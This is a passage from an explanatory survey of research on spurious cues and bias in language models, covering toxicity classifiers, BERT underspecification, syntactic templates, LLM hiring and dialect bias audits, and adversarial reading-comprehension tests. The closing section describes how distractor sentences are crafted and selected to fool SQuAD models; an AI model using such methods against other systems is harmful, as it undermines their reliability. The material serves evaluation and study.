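| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

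The more often comments about an identity were toxic, the more often the model wrongly flagged the harmless ones. It flagged 28% of harmless comments mentioning Black people and 7% of those mentioning Christians. It was also best at catching toxic comments about Black people and worst at catching those about Christians. This is what we would expect if the model treated the identity, or other words common in such comments, as a cue for toxicity. In Ravuru and Srivastava's later experiments on Civil Comments, removing group words sharply lowered the predicted toxicity, which is consistent with this explanation.

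Some of these comments may also be harder to judge. *WILDS* suggests that annotators might disagree more about certain identities, which would make the labels less reliable. If so, the model should lose accuracy on both toxic and harmless comments. The average of the two accuracies is consistent with this, at 75% to 76% for the first four identities in the table and 80% to 82% for the others. The cue and the difficulty probably both contribute. Training a model only on comments about one identity would check this directly, but fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, which is too few.

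### Equal scores, different models

A developer can't assume that two models with the same test score will behave alike after a domain shift. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. If those models rely on different rules, the developer can't use the test score to choose between them.

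Models can learn cues even when the training procedure is not underspecified. Sometimes a cue carries information that nothing else in the training data provides, so the model with the best test score has to use it. Models trained in the same way should then all have the same fault. If the procedure is underspecified, the fault should vary between training runs, even when the data and the network are the same.

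In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. On ordinary MultiNLI examples, all the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

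On HANS they varied far more. The table gives their accuracy on the sentences where each heuristic leads to the wrong answer.

| Heuristic | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The models differed most on some of the simplest sentences. "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators", but one model got every sentence of this type wrong and another got 66% right. A researcher who had trained only one model could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it has partly learned to use it.

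McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many points that fit the data equally well, and that chance decides which one a model reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) tested which of the same 100 models could be connected through parameter settings that all keep the training loss low. The models that relied on lexical overlap formed one cluster and those that generalized better formed another, with a region of higher loss between them.

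All 100 models did badly on the subsequence and constituent sentences, so those heuristics look like a predictable result of training BERT on MultiNLI rather than chance. Underspecification explains lexical overlap better, because the models' results varied there.

Social bias can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training) and fine-tuned each version 20 times to resolve pronouns. The 100 models were almost equally accurate, at 96.0% to 96.5%. They then tested the models on the Winogender sentences. For each job, they measured how much more likely a model was to link the pronoun to that job when the pronoun was female. They compared these differences with the percentage of US workers in each job who are women.

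The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models. Rudinger and colleagues found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different kinds of pronoun resolver. In a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The more accurate models were not reliably more or less stereotyped in either task, so a developer could pick a less biased model without giving up accuracy. But no pronoun model had a correlation near zero, so training on this text always produced some reliance on gender, though chance affected how much.

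Bias depended on the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. Pronoun models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tended to have similar levels of bias. On StereoSet, a test of whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences, the overall scores of the five pretrained networks differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data. A bias score therefore describes one trained model, and comparing two designs requires several runs of each. That was affordable with BERT, but pretraining a current large language model many times would be very expensive.

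### When the form of a question becomes the cue

In the examples so far, the cue is a word or a set of shared words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract cue, the *syntactic template*, which is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most questions with that template are about geography, a model may learn to give a geographical answer whenever it sees that template, whatever the question means.

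They tested this with five versions of each prompt. The examples below use their template for naming the country a place is in, which the model has to complete with "Spain".

| Version | Prompt | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | Everything |
| Synonym | "Catalonia is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | Template and meaning |
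| Antonym | "Catalonia is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | Template |
| Disfluent | "Catalonia operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | Template |
| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Catalonia and" | Meaning |

Shaib and colleagues took their training facts from a database based on Wikipedia and sorted them into 17 relations, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a film's genre. Each relation was a domain with its own template. Every template stated neutrally that two things are connected, so that the wording would not reveal the relation. The dataset had 21,606 examples.

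They fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open language model, in sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters, then tested each model on facts phrased in their own domain's template and in another domain's. For instance, the genre template turns the prompt about Catalonia into a statement that the region "evidently shares an established relationship with" something. The table gives accuracy for the post-trained versions of OLMo 2, first with the domain's own template and then with another domain's.

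| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

With the domain's own template, accuracy on exact, synonym and antonym prompts was between 0.90 and 0.94. With another domain's template, it usually fell by 0.4 to 0.5. Larger models were no more robust, and accuracy fell by similar amounts in models without post-training. The facts were equally familiar in both conditions, so the template must have caused the drop.

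The evidence that the models didn't use the prompt's meaning is weaker. The antonym prompt reverses several words, and to "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be attached, so a model that used the meaning could still answer "Spain". The disfluent prompts are a better test because they keep the parts of speech but destroy the meaning. The models mostly failed on them, so the parts of speech alone were not enough. The models may have relied on the template together with small words such as "is", "to" and "with", or on the sentence making some sense.

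The dataset also makes the link between template and domain unusually strong, because each domain has only one template. In ordinary text, people ask about countries in many ways and use the same sentence patterns for other subjects. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive if it is much more common in one domain than in the data as a whole. The experiment didn't vary the strength of the link, so it can't show how strong a link has to be before a model learns it.

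The neutral wording creates a further problem. If every prompt says only that two things are connected, the template is the main clue to which fact the prompt asks for. When the 7-billion-parameter model saw Catalonia in the template that had stood for "what kind of thing is this?" in training, it answered "province". The researchers counted this as wrong because they wanted "Spain", but it's a sensible answer to the question the model had learned to associate with that template. The experiment shows that language models can easily learn a template as a cue, but not how often they do so when a question's wording makes clear what it is asking.

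Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of instructions made by putting examples from older datasets into fixed templates. OLMo 2's post-training data includes part of it. The researchers combined each example with each available template. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. Then they tested the other four versions of each prompt. On synonym prompts that asked for the sentiment of a tweet, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini from 1.00 to 0.44.

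These results come from more realistic data, but the method of sorting templates could produce a drop on its own. If a template is confusing, the model may get an example wrong with its exact wording, which makes the template count as cross-domain. The synonym version would probably be confusing too, so accuracy would be lower cross-domain even if the model had never linked any template to a domain. The drops do show that the models are sensitive to the form of an instruction. A learned link is a plausible reason, given that Murray and colleagues traced failures of Tülu 3 to incidental patterns in its post-training data, but this test can't confirm it.

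Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on the synonym prompts both in-domain and cross-domain. It had already failed on two thirds of the in-domain prompts once the words changed, so the equal scores aren't evidence that it was robust. On antonym prompts, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. All its in-domain scores on this task are multiples of one sixth and all its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, which suggests they are based on very few prompts. On an NLI task, its synonym score barely changed (0.84 in-domain and 0.81 cross-domain). Shaib and colleagues think Llama may have memorized the examples. They also call their results for Llama and GPT-4o speculative, since they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They tested no models that reason before answering. In a separate experiment, they found that templates can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

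### Was it the cue, or were the new texts harder?

A model can lose accuracy in a new domain even if it never relied on a cue. The new texts may be harder for everyone, or require knowledge the model doesn't have.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate the first possibility with a model that scores 90 on the domain it was trained on, A, and 75 on each of two new domains, B and C. It seems to lose 15 points in both. But a model trained on B scores only 80 there, so just 5 of the 15 points are due to the shift. A model trained on C scores 70, so the model from A does better on C than one trained for it. In general,

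source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty

The source drop compares the model's score in the new domain with its score in its training domain. The target drop compares the same new-domain score with that of a model trained in the new domain. The difference in difficulty is the first model's score in its training domain minus the second model's score in its own. The source drop is the sum of the other two, so 15 = 5 + 10 for B and 15 = −5 + 20 for C.

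Calderon and colleagues applied this to more than 14,000 shifts, covering seven tasks and 21 models. A large source drop often came from a move to a harder domain. Fine-tuned models were usually more accurate in the domain they were trained on, but large language models given only a few examples in the prompt lost less accuracy in new domains and often beat the fine-tuned models there. They conclude that deliberately difficult test sets, such as HANS, exaggerate how much accuracy models lose in ordinary use. This is a good reason not to treat a HANS score as a forecast, though HANS can still reveal which rule a model follows.

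*WILDS* describes a comparison that needs fewer labeled examples than training a separate model for each new domain. It adds half of the new domain's examples to the training set and tests on the other half. In one of its image datasets, the task is to find heads of wheat in photographs. A model trained on European fields was 25.9 points less accurate on fields from other continents than on European ones. When tested on the same photographs as a model that had also trained on some of the new fields, it was 13.7 points less accurate than that model. About half of the apparent loss therefore arose because the new photographs were harder.

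Researchers can also check difficulty by testing people. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100 models built for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They used nearly the same procedure to collect new questions about passages of similar length from other sources, and answered about 1,000 questions from each source themselves.

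| Source of the passages | Average loss of the models (F1 points) | Average loss of people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People's scores fell only slightly on the new questions, so the questions were not much harder for a competent reader. The models did almost as well on a further set of questions about Wikipedia as on the original test, so the method of collecting questions didn't cause the drop in their scores either. The change of source must have caused most of it.

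Even so, these comparisons do not show that the models relied on cues. A model that had simply never seen Reddit's slang or abbreviations would also do worse than people and improve with training on Reddit. More general methods have similar limits. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a loss of accuracy into three parts, which are due to a larger share of hard but familiar examples, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and unfamiliar examples. Its demonstrations use tabular data and images. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates the effect of new inputs from that of changed outcomes and looks for subgroups in which either causes a large drop in performance. For text, the results of these methods depend on what counts as a feature. In the Bayes example, the relation between features and outcomes is the same in both forums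 if the feature is the whole comment, but completely different if the feature is only whether a comment mentions the group.

A more direct test is to divide the examples in the new domain by whether the suspected cue points to the right answer. If the model relies on the cue, it should do well on examples where the cue is right and badly on those where the cue is wrong. If the model lacks knowledge or the texts are harder, it should do worse on both groups.

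*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that test sets generated from templates, such as HANS, change the style of the text, so a low score could partly reflect unfamiliar sentences. But the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained averaged 96% on the HANS sentences where lexical overlap gives the right answer and 28% on those where it gives the wrong one. Both sets have the same artificial style, so style can't explain most of the difference.

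## Which changes of context and dialect bring out social biases?

For a prompted model, the domain includes everything in the prompt. A company's name, a year or the user's dialect can change how the model treats a social group, even when that detail is irrelevant to the task. Such details occur in ordinary use, so bias can appear without anyone trying to elicit it.

### Realistic hiring prompts

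In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They took 111 real IT resumes and changed only the names, so that the same resume seemed to come from a Black or White man or woman. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups.

Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers averaged results over four versions of this instruction, which ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring. The instructions worked in simple prompts that contained little else besides the resume. The gap between Black and White candidates was below two percentage points in four open models and close to zero in three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

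The researchers then added details that an employer might include: Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The gap rose from 2 points to 11 in Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, and was now 6 to 9 points in the commercial models. The models favored Black candidates every time. They also favored women over men, though usually by less. The direction stayed the same with text from General Motors or Palantir.

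Another realistic detail was a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10%. When the commercial models wrote a brief justification before answering, Meta's text alone produced no measurable gap, but the gap returned when the rule was added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test because the newer model rejected nearly every candidate. Across all settings, the average gap reached 12 points.

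Karvonen and Marks didn't establish why these details matter. They suspected phrases about diversity in Meta's text, such as "people from all backgrounds", but gaps of similar size remained in the commercial models after they removed those phrases.

The details may change how many resumes are close calls. Suppose a model scores each resume and adds a small bonus if the name suggests a Black candidate. If 1% of the resumes fall short of the cutoff by less than the bonus, the interview rates differ by one percentage point. If a stricter rule moves the cutoff to where 10% of the resumes are that close, the rates differ by ten points, although the bonus is the same. The gap in a simple prompt may therefore be small because the model's preference rarely decides a case, rather than because the instruction has removed it.

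The models could also infer race from an applicant's college. In another test, the researchers used resumes without names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. They compared Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students but are in the same two cities and have broadly similar academic standing. With Meta's text in the prompt, the models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. In this test and one that combined General Motors' text with the 10% rule, the gaps reached 7.6 points.

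Although colleges differ in more than race, race probably explains much of the gap, because the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activations to neutralize a signal for race that they had derived from other data. None of the prompts had a detailed job description. Most real employers would include one, and it might change the gaps again.

### An audit of 14 models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested more models on far more applications. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they created four pairs of fictitious candidates, or 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model considered one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. The prompt didn't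 mention discrimination.

| Model | Gap in the rate of "yes" answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favor of White candidates |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.01 in favor of Black candidates |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 in favor of Black candidates |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black candidates |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 in favor of Black candidates |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 in favor of Black candidates |
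| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favor of Black candidates |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 in favor of Black candidates |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.40 in favor of Black candidates |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favor of Black candidates |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap |

All the models except GPT-3.5-turbo came out in 2024 or later. For comparison, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and human recruiters favored White names by 1.6 points.

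Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers contribute to a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. To check whether such an imbalance could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

b and c are the two counts. For GPT-3.5-turbo the result is about 186, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Because they tested 14 models, the researchers also applied a threshold 14 times as strict. Seven of the nine gaps in favor of Black candidates meet it, all except those of Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-2.5-flash.

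A model can have a small gap and still respond to names. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it favored the Black candidate in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White candidate in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancel out. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in 547 pairs. Some of these differences may come from associations with particular names rather than with race, but the applicant's name still decided the outcome.

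The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 other models tested favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, although the smallest of these gaps doesn't pass the stricter threshold.

### Have developers overcorrected?

Gao and colleagues think developers overcorrected, so that training models not to disfavor a group made them favor it instead. The direction of the bias changed between 2023 and 2024 in models from several companies, for both race and gender. They also suggest that newer training methods are moving models toward neutrality, since OpenAI's models went from favoring White candidates to favoring Black candidates and then to no significant gap.

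The audit can't confirm this, because it didn't compare any model before and after post-training. It includes only one model from 2023, and the move toward neutrality rests mostly on three OpenAI models that may differ in much besides their post-training. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant gap for race but the largest of all for gender, which is odd if one correction produced both. Still, some change in training is a plausible cause, because human-written text has not turned against White applicants, and human recruiters in the field experiment favored them.

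There is also a dispute over whether a small preference for Black or female candidates is a fault. Gao and colleagues consider it one, because a fair screener treats identical applications identically. A defender could reply that the preference offsets discrimination elsewhere, or that the same record is more impressive from someone who faced more obstacles. An employer might reasonably hold that view, but the employers in Karvonen and Marks' prompts had told the model not to discriminate. The model's failure to follow that instruction is a fault on either view of fairness, and no employer would notice it from a single application.

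Both studies compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, so neither shows that hiring software in general now favors minorities. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a hiring platform that scores applicants with its own assessments. About 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits missed such disparities because they looked at aggregate outcomes. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, though no court has yet decided whether they did.

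The direction of the bias also depends on what the model is asked. A model that is slightly more likely to select a woman for an interview can still make stereotyped choices about which job suits her, as GPT-4 did when it gave Ben the management workshop.

### Place, year and audience

Context can also affect stereotyping outside hiring. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) adapts the stereotype test StereoSet, in which each item offers a stereotyped option, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that is unrelated. It keeps the options the same and varies the introduction, which tells the model where and when it is living, whether it is gossiping or speaking directly, and whether the observer is like or unlike it.

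Each item had 360 versions, one for each combination of 12 countries, five years from 1990 to 2030, three styles of speech and two kinds of observer. Six models answered all the versions of 50 items. The table shows how often each model chose the stereotype and how many percentage points that share rose with each change of context. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

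| Model | Stereotype chosen | Gossip instead of direct speech | Observer unlike instead of like | 1990 instead of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.5% | 4.0* | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.9% | 4.1* | 0.1 | 5.1* |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 70.3% | 3.1* | 13.3* | 6.4* |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 72.3% | 7.0* | 3.0 | 9.1* |
| Grok 4.1 | 77.7% | 1.0 | 11.7* | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5% | 4.8* | 3.2* | 4.9* |

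All 18 differences are positive, but six are not significant after the correction. With only 50 items, that is weak evidence that an effect is absent. Basu and Chakraborty also ran a smaller grid of 72 contexts on all 4,229 StereoSet items with eight models. The year made a difference of 1.5 to 8.0 points in every model. On the fill-in-the-gap items, the kind used in the table, Grok's difference between 1990 and 2030 was again 2.6 points, and this time it was significant.

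Other differences were not confirmed in the bigger set. Grok's large response to the observer disappeared on the gap-filling items, though a 6.5-point difference remained on items that ask for a following sentence. DeepSeek wasn't in the bigger test, so the largest effect in the study is based on 50 items. Gossip made the Llama and Mistral models choose slightly fewer stereotypes on the gap-filling items.

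Basu and Chakraborty report results with and without a context for three models. All three chose the stereotype less often overall when the prompt included a place and a year, by 3 to 17 points. A prompt set in 1990 brings out more stereotypes than one set in 2030, but a prompt with no date may therefore bring out more than either.

These answers are hard to call prejudice because the models had to pick the option that "most people would consider typical". A model that has learned which stereotypes people hold, and that more people held them openly in 1990, could give exactly these answers without applying a stereotype to anyone. Basu and Chakraborty accept that the test may measure such knowledge, but argue that the shifts still matter because an application that relies on a model's judgments of what is typical will be equally unstable. That is a fair reason to test a model in more than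 one context, but it doesn't make the score a measure of bias. Nobody has asked people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models' answers shift more than they should.

A small experiment in which models predicted which of three candidates most hiring managers would prefer has the same weakness. GPT-3.5 chose a Howard University graduate who had led diversity programs about 20% of the time when the year was 2024, but 2% when it was 1985. The lower rate may be an accurate guess about hiring managers in 1985. Claude and Gemini chose the candidate with a Harvard degree and experience at McKinsey every time. The three candidates differed in much more than race, so this experiment does not test for discrimination the way the paired resumes do.

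### What dialect reveals

Names and colleges signal race fairly openly. Dialect does so less openly, and the results point in the opposite direction from the hiring audits.

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes toward dialects with the *matched guise* technique, in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues applied this technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English and asked for traits that describe the author, without mentioning race. The models associated the African American English tweets with more negative traits, and in further tests they were more likely to match the writers with less prestigious jobs. When the prompt mentioned race, the models' associations were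 more positive.

Training on human feedback did not remove this prejudice. According to the paper's abstract, it could widen the gap between the stereotypes models express openly and those they apply covertly. This may explain how a newer model can favor a Black name on a resume and still judge African American English harshly. Developers can easily recognize and penalize a hostile statement about Black people, but a low opinion of somebody's grammar looks harmless, and human raters may share it.

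Post-training may add to the problem. It often uses a *reward model*, which learns from human judgments to score a language model's answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues compared how reward models treat texts in mainstream English and in African American English, which they call African American Language. The reward models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for texts in the dialect, and they steered conversations toward mainstream English. A language model trained with such scores learns to favor standard English. Consistent with this, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favored standard English continuations even when the text so far was in African American English.

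Dialect bias also depends on whether a model judges texts separately or together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning, either one at a time or together, and the bias was stronger when the model saw both. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4's decisions about people. A hiring system that ranks applicants against one another may therefore be more biased than a test of single applications suggests.

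These findings don't show whether the models react to race or to prestige, because African American English differs from standard English in both. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that was designed to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. If the models react to race, they should rate both Nigerian varieties low. If they react to prestige, they should rate Nigerian Standard English above Pidgin, much as they rate standard American English above African American English.

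Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. They had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbors and roommates to test whether bias grows as the relationship gets closer. The experiment produced more than half a million scores, based on how strongly the models linked each writer to adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady". The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

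Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect "and nothing else", because the meaning is the same. That is true in one sense, but the varieties also differ in how often they appear in written text. A model may rate Pidgin low partly because it has seen little Pidgin and understands it less well. A tenant rejected for this reason is no better off than one rejected because of a stereotype, but the two problems might need different remedies. More Pidgin in the training data would improve the model's understanding but might not reduce a stereotype.

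German dialects are a useful comparison because race isn't involved. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) describes a study in which models linked the writers of dialect texts to farm work, anger-management workshops and rural homes. Larger models from the same family were more biased. Telling the models that a person writes in dialect made the bias stronger, whereas mentioning race openly had made the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested more positive. Perhaps developers have trained models to avoid bias when race is mentioned, but not when regional dialect is.

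### Phrasing more common among women

Differences in phrasing can be much subtler than a dialect. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied four features that earlier research has found more often in women's English:

- hedges, such as "maybe" or "I think"
- tag questions, such as "isn't it?"
- expressive adjectives, such as "lovely"
- collective words, such as "we" and "our"

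The researchers took 427 requests that people had sent to a chatbot: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two versions, one with these features and one without. For example, "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" became "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". Human annotators judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites were still requests for the same thing.

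Four models answered both versions. Requests with features more common among women generally led to plainer, less formal answers, with shorter words and a lower reading grade. The effects were clearest for emails and job applications. According to the abstract, the answers were also shorter, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails. The answers were equally polite, even though the requests differed greatly in politeness.

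Adding a name had no such effect. In a further experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to sign the document with a name common among men or among women. The answers did not differ significantly in any measure of complexity, so a gender bias test that swapped only names would have detected no bias.

Whether the difference harms women is less certain. Plain language is often an advantage in an email, and the researchers mostly report whether differences are significant, not how large they are. Some of the difference may also come from text outside the documents. In the example above, the answer to the first request begins with the email's subject line, while the answer to the second begins "I'd be happy to help you compose an email". A friendly introduction like this makes the whole answer less formal, but the user would delete it before sending the email.

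The models may also have simply matched the user's style. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the answer. But that variation includes everything that makes one email differ from another, and the phrasing might explain only a small part of it too. They also checked whether the answers were plainer because they repeated the hedges and other features, and found that this explained only part of the difference.

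The rewritten requests also contained far more of these features than people normally use. In the collection the requests came from, about 5% of prompts had a hedge and fewer than 1% had a tag question, so the effect on an ordinary user is probably smaller than in the experiment. The effect would also depend on how the user writes, not on whether they are a man or a woman.

### Accents

When a model takes speech as input, its output can depend on the speaker's voice as well as the words. The evidence on accents is mixed, and the choice of task seems to matter most.

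*VIBE* (2026) tested such models on recordings of real people and measured how much the models' answers varied with the speaker's accent. In a check on a second collection of recordings, from 24 speakers, the average score for this variation was 8.25 when the speaker asked for advice and 1.97 when the model reviewed a job candidate. A test based only on hiring would therefore have missed most of the effect. The models' bias rankings were similar in both collections (correlation 0.76), so the differences between models are probably real.

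*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) also found a difference in advice. A language model judged how helpful the answers of three speech models were. For one of them, LFM2-Audio, answers to people with a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher than answers to people with an Eastern European accent. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap between accents was 0.14. When the judge compared two answers directly, it preferred those given to Eastern European speakers only 31.6% of the time, and they lost to answers for every other accent. The judge rarely found a difference in respectfulness, where 88% of comparisons were ties. A third method, in which the judge picked the best and worst answers from a group, found no significant difference between any accent and the American one. Because the result depends so much on the scoring method, the bias is either small or confined to particular models.

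Accents matter less when a question has a fixed answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) gave models spoken multiple-choice questions. In its English tests, one version of the speech model Voxtral scored between 78.75% and 80.5% for American, British and Indian voices of both genders. Reversing the order of the options lowered its accuracy by up to 5.25 points, so the order mattered more than the speaker. This doesn't contradict the results on advice, because a multiple-choice test can detect only a failure to understand, and a model can understand two people equally well and still give one of them less useful suggestions.

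### Why removing names is not enough

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. This works when the reader relies on the name, but a language model can infer the same information from the rest of the text, such as the colleges in Karvonen and Marks' test. Amazon's hiring tool had inferred gender in the same way.

Several weak cues can together reveal almost as much as a name. Van Koevering and Field cite evidence that women use tag questions about twice as often as men. If half of all applicants are women, a tag question raises the odds that the writer is a woman from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. Suppose hedges, expressive adjectives and collective words were also each twice as common among women, and the four features occurred independently. The odds for a writer who used all four would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Real features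 are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a long cover letter contains many more than four features.

A model can treat women and men differently without inferring their gender. It may have learned to answer hedged requests in a plainer style without linking hedges to women. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models use phrasing as a proxy for gender, but their measurements leave this open. From the internal activations of a small Llama model, a simple classifier could identify the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, where guessing would get 50%. The two signals were largely independent, which would be unexpected if the model treated hedges as a sign that the user is a woman. If the model doesn't make that link, there is no hidden inference about gender to remove, and women would still get plainer answers more often than men because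 they hedge more often.

Deleting the remaining cues, unlike deleting a name, can remove useful information. An applicant's college is relevant to many jobs, and deleting a cover letter's phrasing would delete the letter itself. Rewriting every text in standard English would hide dialect, but it could also change what the writer meant. A system could transcribe speech and give the model only the text. That would remove the accent and the pitch of the voice, but the transcript would still contain the grammar and word choice that signal a dialect.

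## What do adversarial inputs reveal that ordinary tests miss?

An ordinary test measures how often a model succeeds on typical texts. If a cue gives the right answer in 95% of them, a model that only follows the cue scores 95%. An adversary looks for texts like the other 5%, or writes new ones, and the same model scores zero on those. The hiring and dialect biases described above appeared without anyone targeting a particular model's weak spot, whereas an adversary does target one and can often try many times.

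An adversarial test can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. It may also suggest which rule the model follows, depending on how the adversary changed the text.

### A distracting sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it to the end of passages from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program replaced the name with a similar one and an adjective with its opposite, then inserted a fake answer to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other crowdworkers removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. The program then tried up to five versions on the model and kept the one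 that lowered its score the most.

The adversarial score is the ordinary score with each example replaced by the adversary's version:

Adv(f) = (1/N) Σ v(A(xᵢ, f), f)

Here A alters example xᵢ, possibly after querying the model f, and v scores the model's answer. The score is meaningful only if the altered example stays close to the original and people would still give the listed answer.

The average F1 score of 16 published models, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the test kept the worst result from up to five versions. Someone who answers correctly 95% of the time, with random slips, would get all five versions right only 77% of the time. When the test used a single sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29.

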